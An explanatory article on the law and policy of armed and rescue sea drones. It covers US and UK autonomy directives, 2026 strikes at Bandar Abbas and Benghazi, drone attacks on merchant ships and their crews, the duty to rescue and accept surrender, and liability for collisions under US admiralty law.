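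If 50 of the 200 boats belonged to a militia, a classifier that was still 95% accurate would be right about 86% of the boats it flagged. But a militia boat may be an ordinary trawler with an ordinary crew, and if accuracy fell to 70% on both kinds of boat, only 44% of the flagged boats would belong to the militia. Some boats may also report warship positions one day and fish the next. San Remo's definition depends on a vessel's nature, location, purpose or use, which leaves room to argue that militia membership shows purpose even while the boat is fishing. It is safer to judge a boat by what it is doing to assist the enemy now, which a camera can help establish.

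### What American and British policy require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

The directive defines an **autonomous weapon system** as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A **semi-autonomous** system engages only targets that an operator has selected. A boat that an operator sends to attack a particular pier is semi-autonomous under the directive because the operator chose the target, even if the boat loses its link and steers the last ten miles alone. In the terms used for navigation,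 it would be in full autonomy for those ten miles.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field, although the deputy secretary can waive this when there is an urgent military need. It also requires realistic testing, with new tests after software changes. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or request more instructions from the operator.

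Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. The 2023 edition extended the exemption to operator-supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vessels against "materiel" targets, meaning objects, not people. An incoming explosive USV fits that category, but a speedboat with three men in it does not clearly fit. A navy that relied on the exemption would need software that can tell them apart.

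Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement may be real-time supervision or limits set in advance. Both the British and American policies could allow a boat to attack without a communications link, although the British wording sounds stricter. A British commander would have to justify the limits as a form of human control, while an American one would also have to establish whether the system needs senior approval. Neither policy requires that a person have a minimum number of seconds to stop an attack.

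Lawyers review each new weapon before the British or US navy uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the treaty, and although the United States is not, Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

A reviewer asks, among other things, whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects. A boat carrying a half-ton charge probably passes if an operator sends it to a fixed point. If the same boat uses the 95% classifier to choose targets among small craft, it might pass for use in an empty stretch of sea but fail for use in a fishing ground, so the reviewer has to specify the conditions of use.

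*From technology to law* identifies whether sea drones are warships or means of warfare as the most basic legal question about them, and the answer affects the review. A state that calls its USV a warship might review the gun on deck and overlook the software that aims it. It should review the hull, weapon and software together, and again after retraining, since new software can allow a weapon that attacked only targets chosen by an operator to select its own.

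### How rules of engagement narrow the choice

Law and policy set the outer limits on what a boat may attack. Rules of engagement can be much tighter, and a navy can have software enforce many of them. It could do this, for example, with armed USVs guarding a tanker route that crosses a fishing ground.

The rules might allow attacks only inside a marked **area** that excludes neutral waters, the ferry route and a margin for position error. They might make approval expire after a set **time**, because the fishing fleet may have moved two hours later. They might restrict the **target type** to named enemy warships and ban attacks on anything under 15 metres unless it has already fired. They might limit **autonomy** by letting software steer and track alone, requiring a person's approval to attack, and banning all attacks after the link fails.

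These limits depend on one another. An area limit does not protect anyone if the boat's position reading is wrong, so permission to attack should lapse when its position is in doubt. A ban on small targets protects fishermen but exposes the tankers to small attack boats, so such rules usually include an exception for self-defence, which needs as much care as the ban itself.

### A fast boat of unknown intent

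In October 2000, two men in a small boat detonated explosives alongside the American destroyer *Cole* in Aden harbour, killing 17 sailors. In July 2012, the US Navy supply ship *Rappahannock* fired a heavy machine gun at a small boat approaching it off Dubai, killing one fisherman and injuring three others. The Navy said the boat had ignored repeated warnings, but survivors said they had received none.

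American forces may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning an imminent threat. Speed and a direct course are weak evidence of intent, because fishermen race home before bad weather and young men in fast boats chase ships for fun. A boat one nautical mile away arrives in 90 seconds at 40 knots. An operator who needs a minute to understand the encounter then has 30 seconds to warn the boat and watch for a response.

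A USV has no crew to protect, which removes one of the strongest reasons to fire on an approaching boat. If the boat turns out to be an attacker, the navy would lose a vessel worth about a million dollars. Some states treat an attack on an uncrewed vessel as an attack on their forces and claim a right to defend it, and in wartime a navy may destroy an enemy boat whether or not it is a threat. But when the boat's intent is unknown, losing equipment is easier to accept than possibly killing a fisherman. Instead of firing, the USV can turn away, sound a horn, shine a light or let itself be hit.

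The balance changes if the USV is screening a crewed warship or tanker, because an attack could then kill people aboard that ship. The operator can still use the USV to look more closely and to warn from a distance, which gives the crewed ship time that *Cole* did not have. If doubt remains in wartime, Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual, revised in July 2023, likewise requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information shows otherwise. This presumption does not forbid defensive fire, but a classifier's flag alone would rarely be enough information to overcome it.

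### Bandar Abbas, July 2026

The three Corsairs that attacked Bandar Abbas on 12 July hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility inside a naval base. Naval Today's *US sea drones hit Iran's Bandar Abbas Naval Base* (2026) reports that CENTCOM described the boats as "one-way attack surface drones". According to Altman, the US Navy's uncrewed systems unit in the region, Task Force 59, operated them.

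The first two steps of the sequence look sound. A maintenance facility on a naval base is a fixed object with a known position, and repairing submarines contributes directly to military action. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* that the wider strikes that day were meant to reduce Iran's ability to attack commercial shipping. Destroying the facility would plausibly have served that purpose, though more slowly than destroying a boat ready to sail.

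The third step is harder to judge from outside, because the public accounts do not show what harm the planners expected or who approved the plan. Bases employ civilians, so the attackers would have had to consider who was at work. Since the target was on shore, the rules for attacks on land applied. These call for advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Warning the base would probably have made the surprise attack fail.

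To reach the base, the boats had to cross water that fishermen and merchant ships use. A boat that hit a dhow on the way would have killed civilians, even though the chosen target was lawful. CENTCOM did not say whether anyone was steering, so it is unknown whether a person could have turned a boat away. If an operator chose the building and the software only steered, the boats were semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and the attack would not be evidence that software can choose targets.

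Barrett also notes that President Trump had declared an end to a three-month ceasefire. Whether the United States was legally entitled to resume fighting is a separate question, and the rules on targets bind both sides either way.

### Benghazi, November 2026

On 22 November, Ukrainian USVs sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* at its pier in Benghazi, in eastern Libya, and hit a cargo ship off the coast. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said it had used seven boats. It called both ships "legitimate military targets" (Altman and Rogoway, *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, 2026). Eastern Libyan authorities reported no casualties from the blast in the port, according to Al-Monitor's *Ukraine claims it sank Russian warship off Libya* (2026).

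*Merkury* easily passes the first two steps because it was a commissioned warship of a state at war with Ukraine and had a military helicopter aboard. Treating the cargo ship as a target requires more evidence than its being under sanctions, such as evidence that it carried arms for the enemy. The SBU identified it as *Angara*, a sanctioned vessel that carried Russian military equipment.

The first reports identified the ship as the similar-looking *Ascalon*, and some said it was sailing under the Maltese flag. Altman and Rogoway identify a damaged ship in satellite pictures of the port, taken the next day, as *Angara*, so the SBU's version is more likely. The confusion shows why identifying a ship takes more than matching its outline. A Maltese flag would also have placed the ship under the stricter rules for neutral merchant vessels, which normally require a warning if circumstances permit,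 and no warning appears in the public accounts.

The larger legal difficulty is the location, because Libya is not a party to the war and San Remo forbids hostile acts in neutral waters, including ports. A neutral state may let a warship stay, normally for up to 24 hours, to take on enough food and fuel to reach home. *Merkury* had stopped "for refuelling and resupply", according to the eastern authorities, so the visit may have been lawful. If a warship does misuse a neutral port, its enemy must first notify the neutral state and give it reasonable time to act. If the misuse continues, the enemy may use only the force strictly necessary, and only against a serious and immediate threat that it has no other way to stop in time.

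Ukraine has not published evidence that it met these conditions. It could argue that notice would have been pointless. The recognised government is in Tripoli, while Khalifa Haftar's forces control Benghazi and have close ties to Moscow, as The Dispute Index's *Russia says Benghazi sea drones came from Albania; Albania denies it* (2026) explains. Ukraine could also argue that a victim of aggression need not respect a port that shelters the aggressor's ships. San Remo makes no such general exception, so on the public evidence *Merkury* was a lawful kind of target, but the law probably forbade attacking it there. The cargo ship's case depends on whether it was inside Libya's territorial sea, which the description "off the coast" does not establish.

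Nobody has established where the boats were launched. The SBU said they came from a "mothership", but did not name it or give its position. The Associated Press cited an initial investigation that pointed to a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya. On 2 December, Russia's foreign ministry said the boats had left from the Albanian coast and that Ukrainian personnel in western Libya, deployed alongside NATO troops, had guided them in the final stage. Al-Monitor's *Russia says Ukraine used Albanian coast for attacks on Russian vessels* (2026) notes that the ministry gave no evidence for the guidance claim. Albania denied any part in the attack and on 7 December was asking for an independent international review, according to the Ukrainian news site For-UA, citing Bloomberg.

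Altman and Rogoway think it more likely than not that a mothership was involved, though they note that Ukraine would have reason to mislead. Their reading seems fair. A long-range USV could cover the roughly 530 miles between Albania and Benghazi, but the distance alone doesn't establish that one made the voyage.

The launch point affects other states, but not whether *Merkury* was a military objective. If the boats left from Albanian or western Libyan territory, Ukraine used a neutral country as a base of operations, which San Remo also forbids, and Russia could demand that the country stop it. Launching from a ship on the high seas would avoid that breach. But if that ship was a merchant vessel, it became a military objective by taking part in the attack, and Russian commanders now have a reason to suspect other cargo ships in the Mediterranean.

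The dispute also concerns who controlled the boats. In Russia's account, people guided them to their targets. The SBU said the USVs "located the targets", which could mean that either software or operators found them. The SBU's video shows the view from several boats during the attack, so at least some of them were sending pictures. If those pictures arrived live, someone at the SBU could probably have seen a ferry or a fishing boat in the way.

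## Attacks on merchant ships and the rescue of people at sea

Sea drones have hit merchant ships in the Black Sea, the Red Sea, the Gulf region and, with Ukraine's attack off Libya in November 2026, the Mediterranean. Journalists often write only "drone", which can mean an aircraft or a boat, so the table lists only attacks involving at least one uncrewed boat.

| Ship and flag | Date and place | People aboard | Attacker's stated reason | Who was steering |
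|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sig*, Russia | August 2023, near the Kerch Strait | 11, none hurt | It carried fuel for Russian forces | Probably a Ukrainian operator, by video |
| *Tutor*, Liberia | 12 June 2024, Red Sea | 22, one presumed dead | Its owner traded with Israeli ports | Unknown |
| *Magic Seas*, Liberia | 6 July 2025, Red Sea | 22, all rescued | Its owner traded with Israeli ports | Unknown |
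| *Eternity C*, Liberia | 7 July 2025, Red Sea | 25, at least four believed dead | It was bound for Israel | Unknown |
| *Kairos* and *Virat*, Gambia | 28 November 2025, off Turkey | About 45, all survived | To cut Russia's oil income | Probably Ukrainian operators, by video |
| *MKD Vyom*, Marshall Islands | Early March 2026, off Oman | One killed | None known | Unknown |
| *Contship Jet*, Liberia | 28 October 2026, off Bulgaria | 18, all rescued | None | Probably a person, remotely |

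The Houthis presented their attacks as support for the Palestinians in Gaza. An unmanned boat hit *Tutor* in the stern and flooded the engine room, and the ship sank within a week. Video of the attack appears to show dummies on the boat, posed as fishermen. This disguise puts real fishermen in danger, because it gives armed guards on other ships a reason to fire at any skiff that comes close.

In July 2025, gunmen in skiffs also fired on *Magic Seas* and *Eternity C*. People in those skiffs could have steered the explosive boats by sight, without a satellite link, but nobody has shown that they did. The Houthis chose ships based on their owners' dealings with Israel. They sometimes relied on outdated ownership records, so some crews came under attack because of human error.

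Ukraine's military argument for attacking *Sig*, which it said supplied Russian troops, is more direct than its argument for attacking tankers for the money they earn. *Kairos* and *Virat* were sailing empty, which reduced the danger of pollution. Ukraine's security service published video from the attacking boats, so their operators could probably see what they were about to hit. The number of other ships its sea drones have struck is less clear. Pruchnicka (2026), in *Ukrainian Drones Hit 20 Russian Vessels in Black Sea*, quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that drones struck 17 oil tankers, two gas tankers and a tugboat in one July night, but does not specify the kind of drone.

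Omani authorities blamed a drone boat for the explosion in *MKD Vyom*'s engine room. Later in March, explosions set two more tankers on fire off Iraq and killed at least one sailor. Iraqi officials blamed boats packed with explosives, but nobody has established whether anyone was steering them.

The IMO's May 2026 resolution on the attacks around Hormuz can only urge states to stop. The IMO's safety committee will have its first chance to respond to the October sinkings in the Black Sea when it meets in December.

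### How many ships and sailors in the Black Sea?

A NATO official told Newsweek in early November that Russia and Ukraine had between them attacked 442 commercial vessels in the Black Sea since the start of the year, and that 40 civilians had died (Cook, 2026, *Russian drones sank civilian ship on NATO's doorstep, official says*). This is the broadest count, and it averages about 1.4 ships a day. It does not separate sea drones from other weapons, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous USVs are.

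The deaths were also unevenly distributed, which an average of one for every 11 ships does not show. MarineLink's *French Maritime Patrol Plane Extends Stay After Black Sea Cargo Vessel Attacks* (2026) reports that at least nine cargo ships were hit near Romania and Bulgaria in October, with some 34 sailors dead or missing. If the official's count of 40 deaths includes missing sailors, most of those deaths occurred near these two countries in that month. If it excludes them, the actual toll for the year is probably well above 40.

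Other October totals are lower, partly because they cover different waters and dates. MarineLink's *Crew Safe After Containership Struck by Drones Off Bulgaria* (2026) counts at least six ships and about two dozen probable deaths, but only off Bulgaria. The Insider's *Merchant ship attacked off the coast of Bulgaria* (2026) includes Romania and also counts nine ships.

Three sinkings account for 25 of the 34 dead or missing:

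- About a week before 13 October, a cargo ship sank off Bulgaria with the loss of nine Syrians and one Egyptian, according to MarineLink's *Black Sea Drone Attack Sinks Cargo Ship, Leaves 11 Missing* (2026).
- On 13 October, the Guinea-Bissau-flagged *HS Dignity* sank off the Bulgarian village of Krapets. Rescuers saved five of the crew, and 11 were missing.
- On 23 October, the Comoros-flagged *Khoryv* caught fire and sank about 13 nautical miles off Constanța. One sailor died and three were missing out of 13, according to ABC News' *A drone hit and sank a cargo vessel* (2026).

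Reports attribute all three to drones without specifying boats or aircraft. Both were in the area, and Romanian pilots had shot down two drones over the sea the weekend before *Khoryv* sank. It is also unclear which type hit three ships near Romania's Sulina canal in November. Romania scrambled fighter jets, according to gCaptain's *Three Ships Struck By Drones In Black Sea Near Romanian Shipping Canal* (2026), which would make more sense against aircraft but does not prove that aircraft were responsible. Anyone using these deaths as evidence about USVs would first have to find out which weapon caused them.

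### The sinking of *Contship Jet*

*Contship Jet* was carrying 421 containers from Haifa in Israel to Constanța, with a crew of 14 Filipinos and four Ukrainians, when three sea drones hit it on 28 October 2026. Its owner and the Bulgarian government both describe it as a container ship, which fits its cargo, although Euronews' *Unseen images of drone sinking Greek tanker off Bulgarian coast* (2026) calls it a tanker.

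Bulgaria's defence minister placed the attack about 21 nautical miles southeast of Shabla, while The DeepDraft's *Contship Jet Hit Off Bulgaria* (2026) puts it about 17 miles east of Cape Kaliakra. These positions are consistent with each other and with the coordinates that a navigational warning later gave for the ship's drifting containers. The ship was outside Bulgaria's territorial sea but within its exclusive economic zone, where Bulgaria controls resources such as fish and gas but foreign ships may sail freely.

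A French Atlantique 2 patrol aircraft spotted the boats before they struck. Cook reports that, according to Bulgarian authorities, the sighting came roughly half an hour before the impact, which gave the ship's crew time to evacuate. The aircraft's commander said his crew had notified the ship and the authorities an hour ahead. He added that the aircraft could detect such boats but not stop them.

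It is unclear whether everyone had left before the first explosion. The Bulgarian transport ministry logged the first report at 12:01 and the crew's departure at 12:13, according to The DeepDraft. ABC News' *Drones strike a container ship off Bulgaria's Black Sea coast* (2026) puts the attack shortly before 13:00, which would mean the ship was already empty. But a crew member on board reportedly filmed one of the boats approaching at high speed, so some of the crew may still have been aboard for at least one hit.

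Even 15 minutes' warning can save a crew, because international safety rules require cargo ships to be able to launch their lifeboats and rafts, fully loaded, within ten minutes of the order to abandon ship. Half an hour also leaves time to wake people, put on lifejackets and send a distress call. The 11 people missing from *HS Dignity* after drones hit it overnight suggest the danger of attacking without warning, although darkness also made escape and rescue harder. Drones hit the Maltese-flagged *Chelsea 3* the same night, and all 15 of its crew survived.

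Bulgarian naval and border police vessels took *Contship Jet*'s crew to Varna. The ship was still afloat that evening with three holes in its port side, but the maritime administration confirmed the next day that it had sunk. More than 20 containers drifted away, some carrying dangerous goods. Netscape News' *Ship sinks off Bulgaria's Black Sea coast after being hit by drones* (2026) lists lithium-ion batteries, flammable liquids and gases among the cargo. The navy's first samples showed no pollution. A floating container barely breaks the surface, so a crewed ship or a USV could easily hit one at night.

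### Who attacked it?

Ambrey, a maritime risk company, studied the crew's footage and described a matte black boat five or six metres long, probably a variant of the Russian Murena-300S. *Greek Containership Sunk by Naval Drones Off Bulgaria* (Schuler, 2026) also reports that Ambrey thought the boat's manoeuvres indicated remote control. A former senior Ukrainian naval officer said the boat did not resemble any Ukrainian type he knew, but he is not a neutral witness.

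The NATO official who spoke to Newsweek attributed the sinking to Russian sea drones. The official cited design features of the electronics and said another intelligence source had identified the boats as Russian with "100 percent certainty". NATO has not published the evidence for either statement.

Russia denied involvement in the recent attacks. After the earlier sinkings, its ambassador in Sofia suggested that a third party might be trying to provoke a conflict. Bulgarian Prime Minister Rumen Radev told parliament that logic pointed to Russia but "we cannot prove it" (Winnipeg Free Press, *Bulgaria says Russia was likely behind Black Sea drone strikes*, 2026). Cook reports that Radev also avoided confirming that Russia sank *Contship Jet* but promised to summon the Russian envoy if that was established.

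Russia was probably responsible. Analysts working from video and officials citing intelligence reached the same conclusion, and Ukraine had little to gain from sinking a ship bound for a friendly country. The case would be stronger if NATO published its evidence because, as with the boat in the Greek cave, the type of craft alone does not prove who launched it.

### Deliberate attack or machine error?

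Somebody almost certainly meant to hit *Contship Jet*. Three boats are very unlikely to hit the same ship by accident, and video that Reuters verified shows one of them running alongside the ship and then turning towards its hull. If Ambrey is right about the remote control, a person carried out the attack while watching an image of a container ship.

The attackers may still have been wrong about what the ship was carrying or where it was going. An operator who relies on a false AIS message or an old cargo record can deliberately hit the wrong ship. The NATO official's working assumption was that Russia was attacking commercial ships on purpose, but did not necessarily intend to do so inside NATO members' territorial waters. This assessment comes from an ally of one side, and no captured order or intercepted message is public.

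No one has shown that software selected a merchant ship by mistake in any of the table's cases. Ukraine and the Houthis claimed their attacks and gave reasons for them. Better recognition software would probably not have prevented these attacks, since the people who ordered them wanted to hit those ships. The cases are not evidence that autonomous target selection is safe, because there is no sign that any of these boats used it.

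Machine or link failures have also endangered civilians. The Ukrainian boat that exploded in Constanța in June was out of its operators' control and reached a busy port that no one had chosen as a target. Fallback behaviour and safe-and-arm devices address the danger from such failures, but protecting ships from deliberate attacks takes surveillance, warnings and political pressure.

Bulgaria's president called for a moratorium on drone attacks against commercial shipping and civilian infrastructure, and the defence ministers of Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey demanded an immediate end to attacks on merchant ships. Turkey's minister warned both Ukraine and Russia. A moratorium would be hard to enforce while attackers can deny launching a boat, but it would at least cover the attacks that states openly claim.

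### The duty to rescue

Mariners must help anyone in danger at sea, whatever that person's nationality. Article 98 of UNCLOS requires states to make the masters of their ships assist people in danger of being lost and go to the rescue of people in distress as fast as possible. A master need not put the ship, its crew or its passengers in serious danger to do so. Under SOLAS, a master who receives a distress call and does not respond must record the reason in the log.

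A USV can enter burning or mined water without risking a crew, which weakens a common excuse for not attempting a rescue. But the rules are written for a ship's master, and a fully autonomous boat may have nobody in contact who can decide to turn back for a swimmer. A navy can meet the purpose of the rules by having its boats report possible survivors and giving a named officer the duty to respond. It also has to decide beforehand whether a boat should break radio silence to report people in the water.

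In war, the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 also requires the parties, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" without delay to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick, including those of the enemy. What is possible depends on the danger and on the vessels available. A commander need not send a rescue ship into a missile battle, but must not ignore survivors because rescuing them is inconvenient.

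Governments have already argued over submarines, which, like small USVs, have no room for survivors. A 1936 protocol on submarine warfare forbids a warship to sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another ship is near enough to make them safe in the existing sea and weather. Lawyers disagree about how far the protocol protects a merchant ship that has become a military objective. For other merchant ships, the same reasoning applies to USVs, since a navy should not escape the duty by choosing a weapon too small to fulfil it.

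### What a boat without a crew can do

At about three in the morning on 9 June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter went down near the coast of Oman with two people aboard. A Corsair picked them up and took them to another spot at sea, where a helicopter hoisted them up. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) reports that the rescue took about two hours and that both were in stable condition. A US military spokesman said commanders chose the boat because it was close and capable.

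*In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (Novelly, 2026) notes that the Corsair had been in the region only since March. The US military did not say what caused the crash, although President Trump blamed Iran, according to *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members* (ABC News, 2026). Later in 2026, a US sea drone also picked up an F-16 pilot.

These rescues show that a small USV can reach people quickly and carry them away from danger. Public accounts do not make clear whether a person or software was steering, so the rescues are not evidence that software can find swimmers and manoeuvre safely beside them. Military aircrew also train to survive in the water and usually carry a beacon or radio, whereas a merchant sailor who jumps overboard at night may have only a lifejacket with a small light.

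A beacon makes a large difference to the search. Suppose a USV searches at 10 knots, and its thermal camera can reliably detect a swimmer within 200 metres on either side. It covers 7.4 square kilometres an hour. If the survivors could be anywhere within three nautical miles of the last known position, the area is

π × 5.56² = 97 square kilometres

and one boat needs about 13 hours to cover it. Six boats need a little over two hours, provided that their search tracks do not overlap. The Black Sea off Bulgaria is about 17°C in mid-October, and common survival tables give a person without a protective suit two to seven hours before exhaustion in such water. A beacon that is accurate to 100 metres removes almost all of the search. Waves, which can hide a swimmer from a low camera, lengthen it.

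Somebody with a broken arm or numb hands cannot climb aboard alone, and an unmanned vessel has no crew to pull them in. The operator has to approach slowly and stop the propeller before anyone comes near it. A net, a ramp near the waterline or a raft on a rope would help people get aboard, and a loudspeaker would let the operator tell them when it is safe to approach.

A Corsair can carry 454 kilograms, which is enough for five people if each weighs 90 kilograms in wet clothes and a lifejacket and the boat has no other load. *Contship Jet*'s crew of 18 would have needed four boats. A USV may do more good by dropping rafts and staying beside them with its lights on until a crewed ship arrives. It cannot treat bleeding, hypothermia or burns, so survivors still need to reach a medic.

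USVs might help most when other rescuers cannot operate. Bad weather and poor visibility kept helicopters from reaching *Khoryv*, although rescuers saved nine people without them. A small USV could search in such conditions without endangering a helicopter crew, but waves would make survivors harder to see and lift out of the water.

Survivors may also be afraid of a USV sent to rescue them, especially if similar boats have just attacked their ship. Sailors in the water cannot tell a patrol Corsair from an armed one. Bright colours, lights and an operator's voice would reassure them. The Geneva Convention gives special protection to small craft that states or official lifeboat institutions use for coastal rescue, as far as operations permit. A navy could dedicate some unarmed USVs to that work, but it would have to keep them out of combat. Disguising an attack boat as a lifeboat would break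 the law and make sailors afraid of real lifeboats.

### What one-way attack boats leave behind

A one-way attack boat cannot pick anyone up, but its operators can still help survivors. They know exactly where the ship was, may have seen people on deck, and are often ashore, where they can easily call for help. They should at least report the position to the nearest rescue centre, which puts them at almost no military disadvantage once the explosion has revealed the attack. The Geneva Convention also allows the parties to the conflict to ask nearby neutral ships to take survivors aboard.

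A navy could do more to save survivors by planning the rescue with the attack. It might keep one boat back with cameras and rafts, or attack where a crewed ship can reach survivors. A boat waiting near the wreck could be captured, and rafts take up space that could hold explosives. These are good reasons not to keep a boat back in some battles, but they are much weaker when the target is an unescorted merchant ship, because no warship is there to threaten the boat.

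Attacking with several boats in succession also endangers people abandoning the ship. Crews lower lifeboats beside the hull, where the next charge may explode, and an underwater blast can kill swimmers some distance away. Before sending in another boat, the operator has to look for lifeboats and people in the water. If the ship is already sinking, another hit may add little military advantage and kill people the law now protects. Software with a fixed order to attack at one-minute intervals would not check for lifeboats or swimmers unless someone had programmed it to.

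### How could a crew surrender to a USV?

People have surrendered to uncrewed craft before. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island off Kuwait waved white cloths at a small American aerial drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. The surrender worked because people on the ship were watching the drone's video. In Ukraine, Russian soldiers have followed aerial drones to the Ukrainian lines after an operator saw their signals.

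Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. This includes anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A ship's crew can show this intention by lowering the flag, taking to the lifeboats, signalling by radio, showing a white flag, or gathering on deck away from the guns. The rule protects combatants who surrender, but most merchant sailors are civilians and are protected from deliberate attack even if they do not surrender. Their ship may still be a lawful target.

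Time is short. A boat at 35 knots covers a nautical mile in about 103 seconds, and a large ship cannot stop in that distance. An operator should therefore accept a clear signal from a ship that is still moving. At night, a lowered flag is invisible on a thermal camera, so the boat needs a radio that the crew can reach and an operator who can understand the reply. The following procedure would make surrender practical:

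1. The operator turns the boat away and stops it several hundred metres from the ship.
2. She tells the crew by radio or loudspeaker to stop the engines, leave the weapons and gather where the camera can see them.
3. The boat keeps watch while a crewed ship comes to take charge of them.
4. If no crewed ship can come, she orders the vessel to a port or lets it go.

The crew might only be pretending to surrender. They could disable the USV's antenna with a rifle, or restart their engines once it stops. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is unlawful, and a ship that resumes fighting or flees can become a target again. A USV's operator can wait to see what the crew does because she is out of range of the guns, whereas a captain who hesitates in front of an armed enemy ship risks his own crew.

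Surrender is hardest to recognise when an autonomous boat has no link to its operators. One view is that a navy that sends a boat without a live picture has chosen not to see a white flag, and remains responsible for the result. The opposing view is that torpedoes and long-range missiles cannot recognise surrender either, and the law does not ban them on that ground. The comparison with a missile is fair for the last minute of an attack, but it weakens the longer the boat runs without contact, because the target's crew has more time to surrender or abandon ship.

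A navy could require the boat to break off its attack if no person has looked at the target within a set time. Software could also abort the attack when it detects lifeboats or a white flag, but if it failed to detect them, the boat would kill people who had surrendered. Such a detector is useful as an additional safeguard, but it is a poor reason to remove an operator who might have seen the flag.

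## Who answers for the harm

When a crewed warship hits a fishing boat, investigators usually start with the captain and the officer on watch. When a USV hits one, the person at fault may be a supervisor ashore, a commander, an official who approved the vessel or a programmer at a private company. How the law treats each of them depends heavily on whether the harm happens in peacetime or in combat. Both invented cases below involve the US Navy, because American courts have dealt with several similar claims against it.

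### A fishing boat in peacetime

A seven-metre patrol USV is travelling at 15 knots under supervised autonomy, 20 miles off a foreign coast. The manufacturer retrained its camera software a week earlier, and the new version classifies low wooden hulls as waves. Navy officials approved the update after checking only that the boat still followed its waypoints. The supervisor is watching four boats and hears no alarm. The USV runs down a fishing boat, destroying it and killing one of the three men aboard.

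Liability for a collision depends on fault. The fishermen must show that the USV broke the COLREGs or that somebody handled it carelessly, and that this caused the damage. Fletcher and colleagues expect courts to hold a remote operator or an autonomous vessel to the same standard as a lookout on a crewed ship, and to reject reliance on technology as an excuse. Under an American rule from 1874, a vessel that broke a safety rule must prove that the breach could not have caused the collision. A 1910 treaty that many other maritime countries follow has no such presumption, and it does not cover warships.

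US courts divide the damages in proportion to fault. If the fishing boat was worth $200,000 and its crew were 20% at fault for keeping no lookout, the owner can recover $160,000.

| Who | What somebody must prove | Main defence | What the victims can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | She neglected her watch | She had four boats to watch and no alarm | Nothing from her personally |
| Commander | He sent out a boat he knew was unfit, or gave the supervisor too many | He relied on the Navy's approval | Nothing from him personally |
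| Approving officials | They skipped tests that the Navy's rules required | The rules left the choice of tests to them | Nothing personally, but their fault supports the claim against the state |
| Manufacturer | The retrained software was defective and caused the collision | The Navy approved a precise design | Damages, if the defence fails |
| State | Its boat or its staff were at fault | The claimant's country does not allow similar suits, or the decision was one of policy | Damages in proportion to fault |

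The first three rows list no compensation because, under US law, the only civil remedy for a mistake by government staff at sea is a suit against the government. The Navy can still court-martial them. After the 2017 collisions, the captain of *John S. McCain* pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy charged the captain of *Fitzgerald* with negligent homicide but later dropped all charges. The fishermen's own country could not prosecute the supervisor, because after a collision on the high seas UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the accused person's own state to do so.

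### Suing the US government

Until 1925, if a US warship damaged a ship, the owner could only ask Congress to pass a special law to pay him. The Public Vessels Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*, lets him sue the government instead, but on worse terms than he would have against a private shipowner.

A foreigner may sue only if his own country lets Americans bring similar claims. This condition defeated a claim by a Philippine company whose fishing vessel, *Orient*, sank after colliding with the destroyer USS *Parsons*. A trial court found that the Philippines did not offer equal treatment. In *United States v. United Continental Tuna Corp.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the company could not avoid the condition by suing under a more generous shipping statute, even though Americans owned most of the company. The dead man's family in the invented case could lose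 for the same reason, however careless the Navy had been.

The Act also rules out interest for the period before judgment. If the case takes four years, the owner of the fishing boat loses about $32,000 in interest at a simple rate of 5%. In wartime, the Navy can have the case paused if it would interfere with operations.

Crew members need not testify unless the Navy or the vessel's commanding officer agrees. It is unclear whether this rule covers a supervisor in an office. The Navy argues that remote operators can be a warship's crew, and if a court accepted that in this case, she could decline to testify. If she is not crew, the fishermen's lawyers could question her more easily, but the Navy's claim that the boat is a warship would be weaker.

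The government can also use a shipowner's right to limit liability to the vessel's value after the accident, which for a wrecked USV is almost nothing. For deaths and injuries, the statute sets a minimum fund of $420 a ton, or $2,100 for a boat measuring five tons. The limit does not apply if the owner's managers knew or should have known of the fault. Since officials ashore approved the update, a court would probably refuse to limit the government's liability.

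The government's remaining defence is that courts may not second-guess policy. The Fourth Circuit's *Wu Tien Li-Shou v. United States of America* (2015) notes that every federal appeals court to consider the question has read an exception for "discretionary functions" into the Act. The decision to buy uncrewed boats plainly falls within that exception, but the decision about how much to test an update is less clear. If Navy instructions require a full retest after retraining, officials had no discretion to skip it and the exception does not apply. If the instructions leave testing to officials' judgment, the claim could fail. A navy with vague testing rules is therefore better protected in court than one with strict rules. The fishermen's lawyers would do better to rely on the failure to keep a proper lookout that day, which is an ordinary navigation error.

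### The manufacturer's defence

The fishermen can sue the manufacturer in an American court without meeting the reciprocity condition. The manufacturer's best defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), the Supreme Court protected contractors from liability for defects in some designs that the government had selected. To use this defence, the company must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that it warned the government of any dangers known to the company but not to the government.

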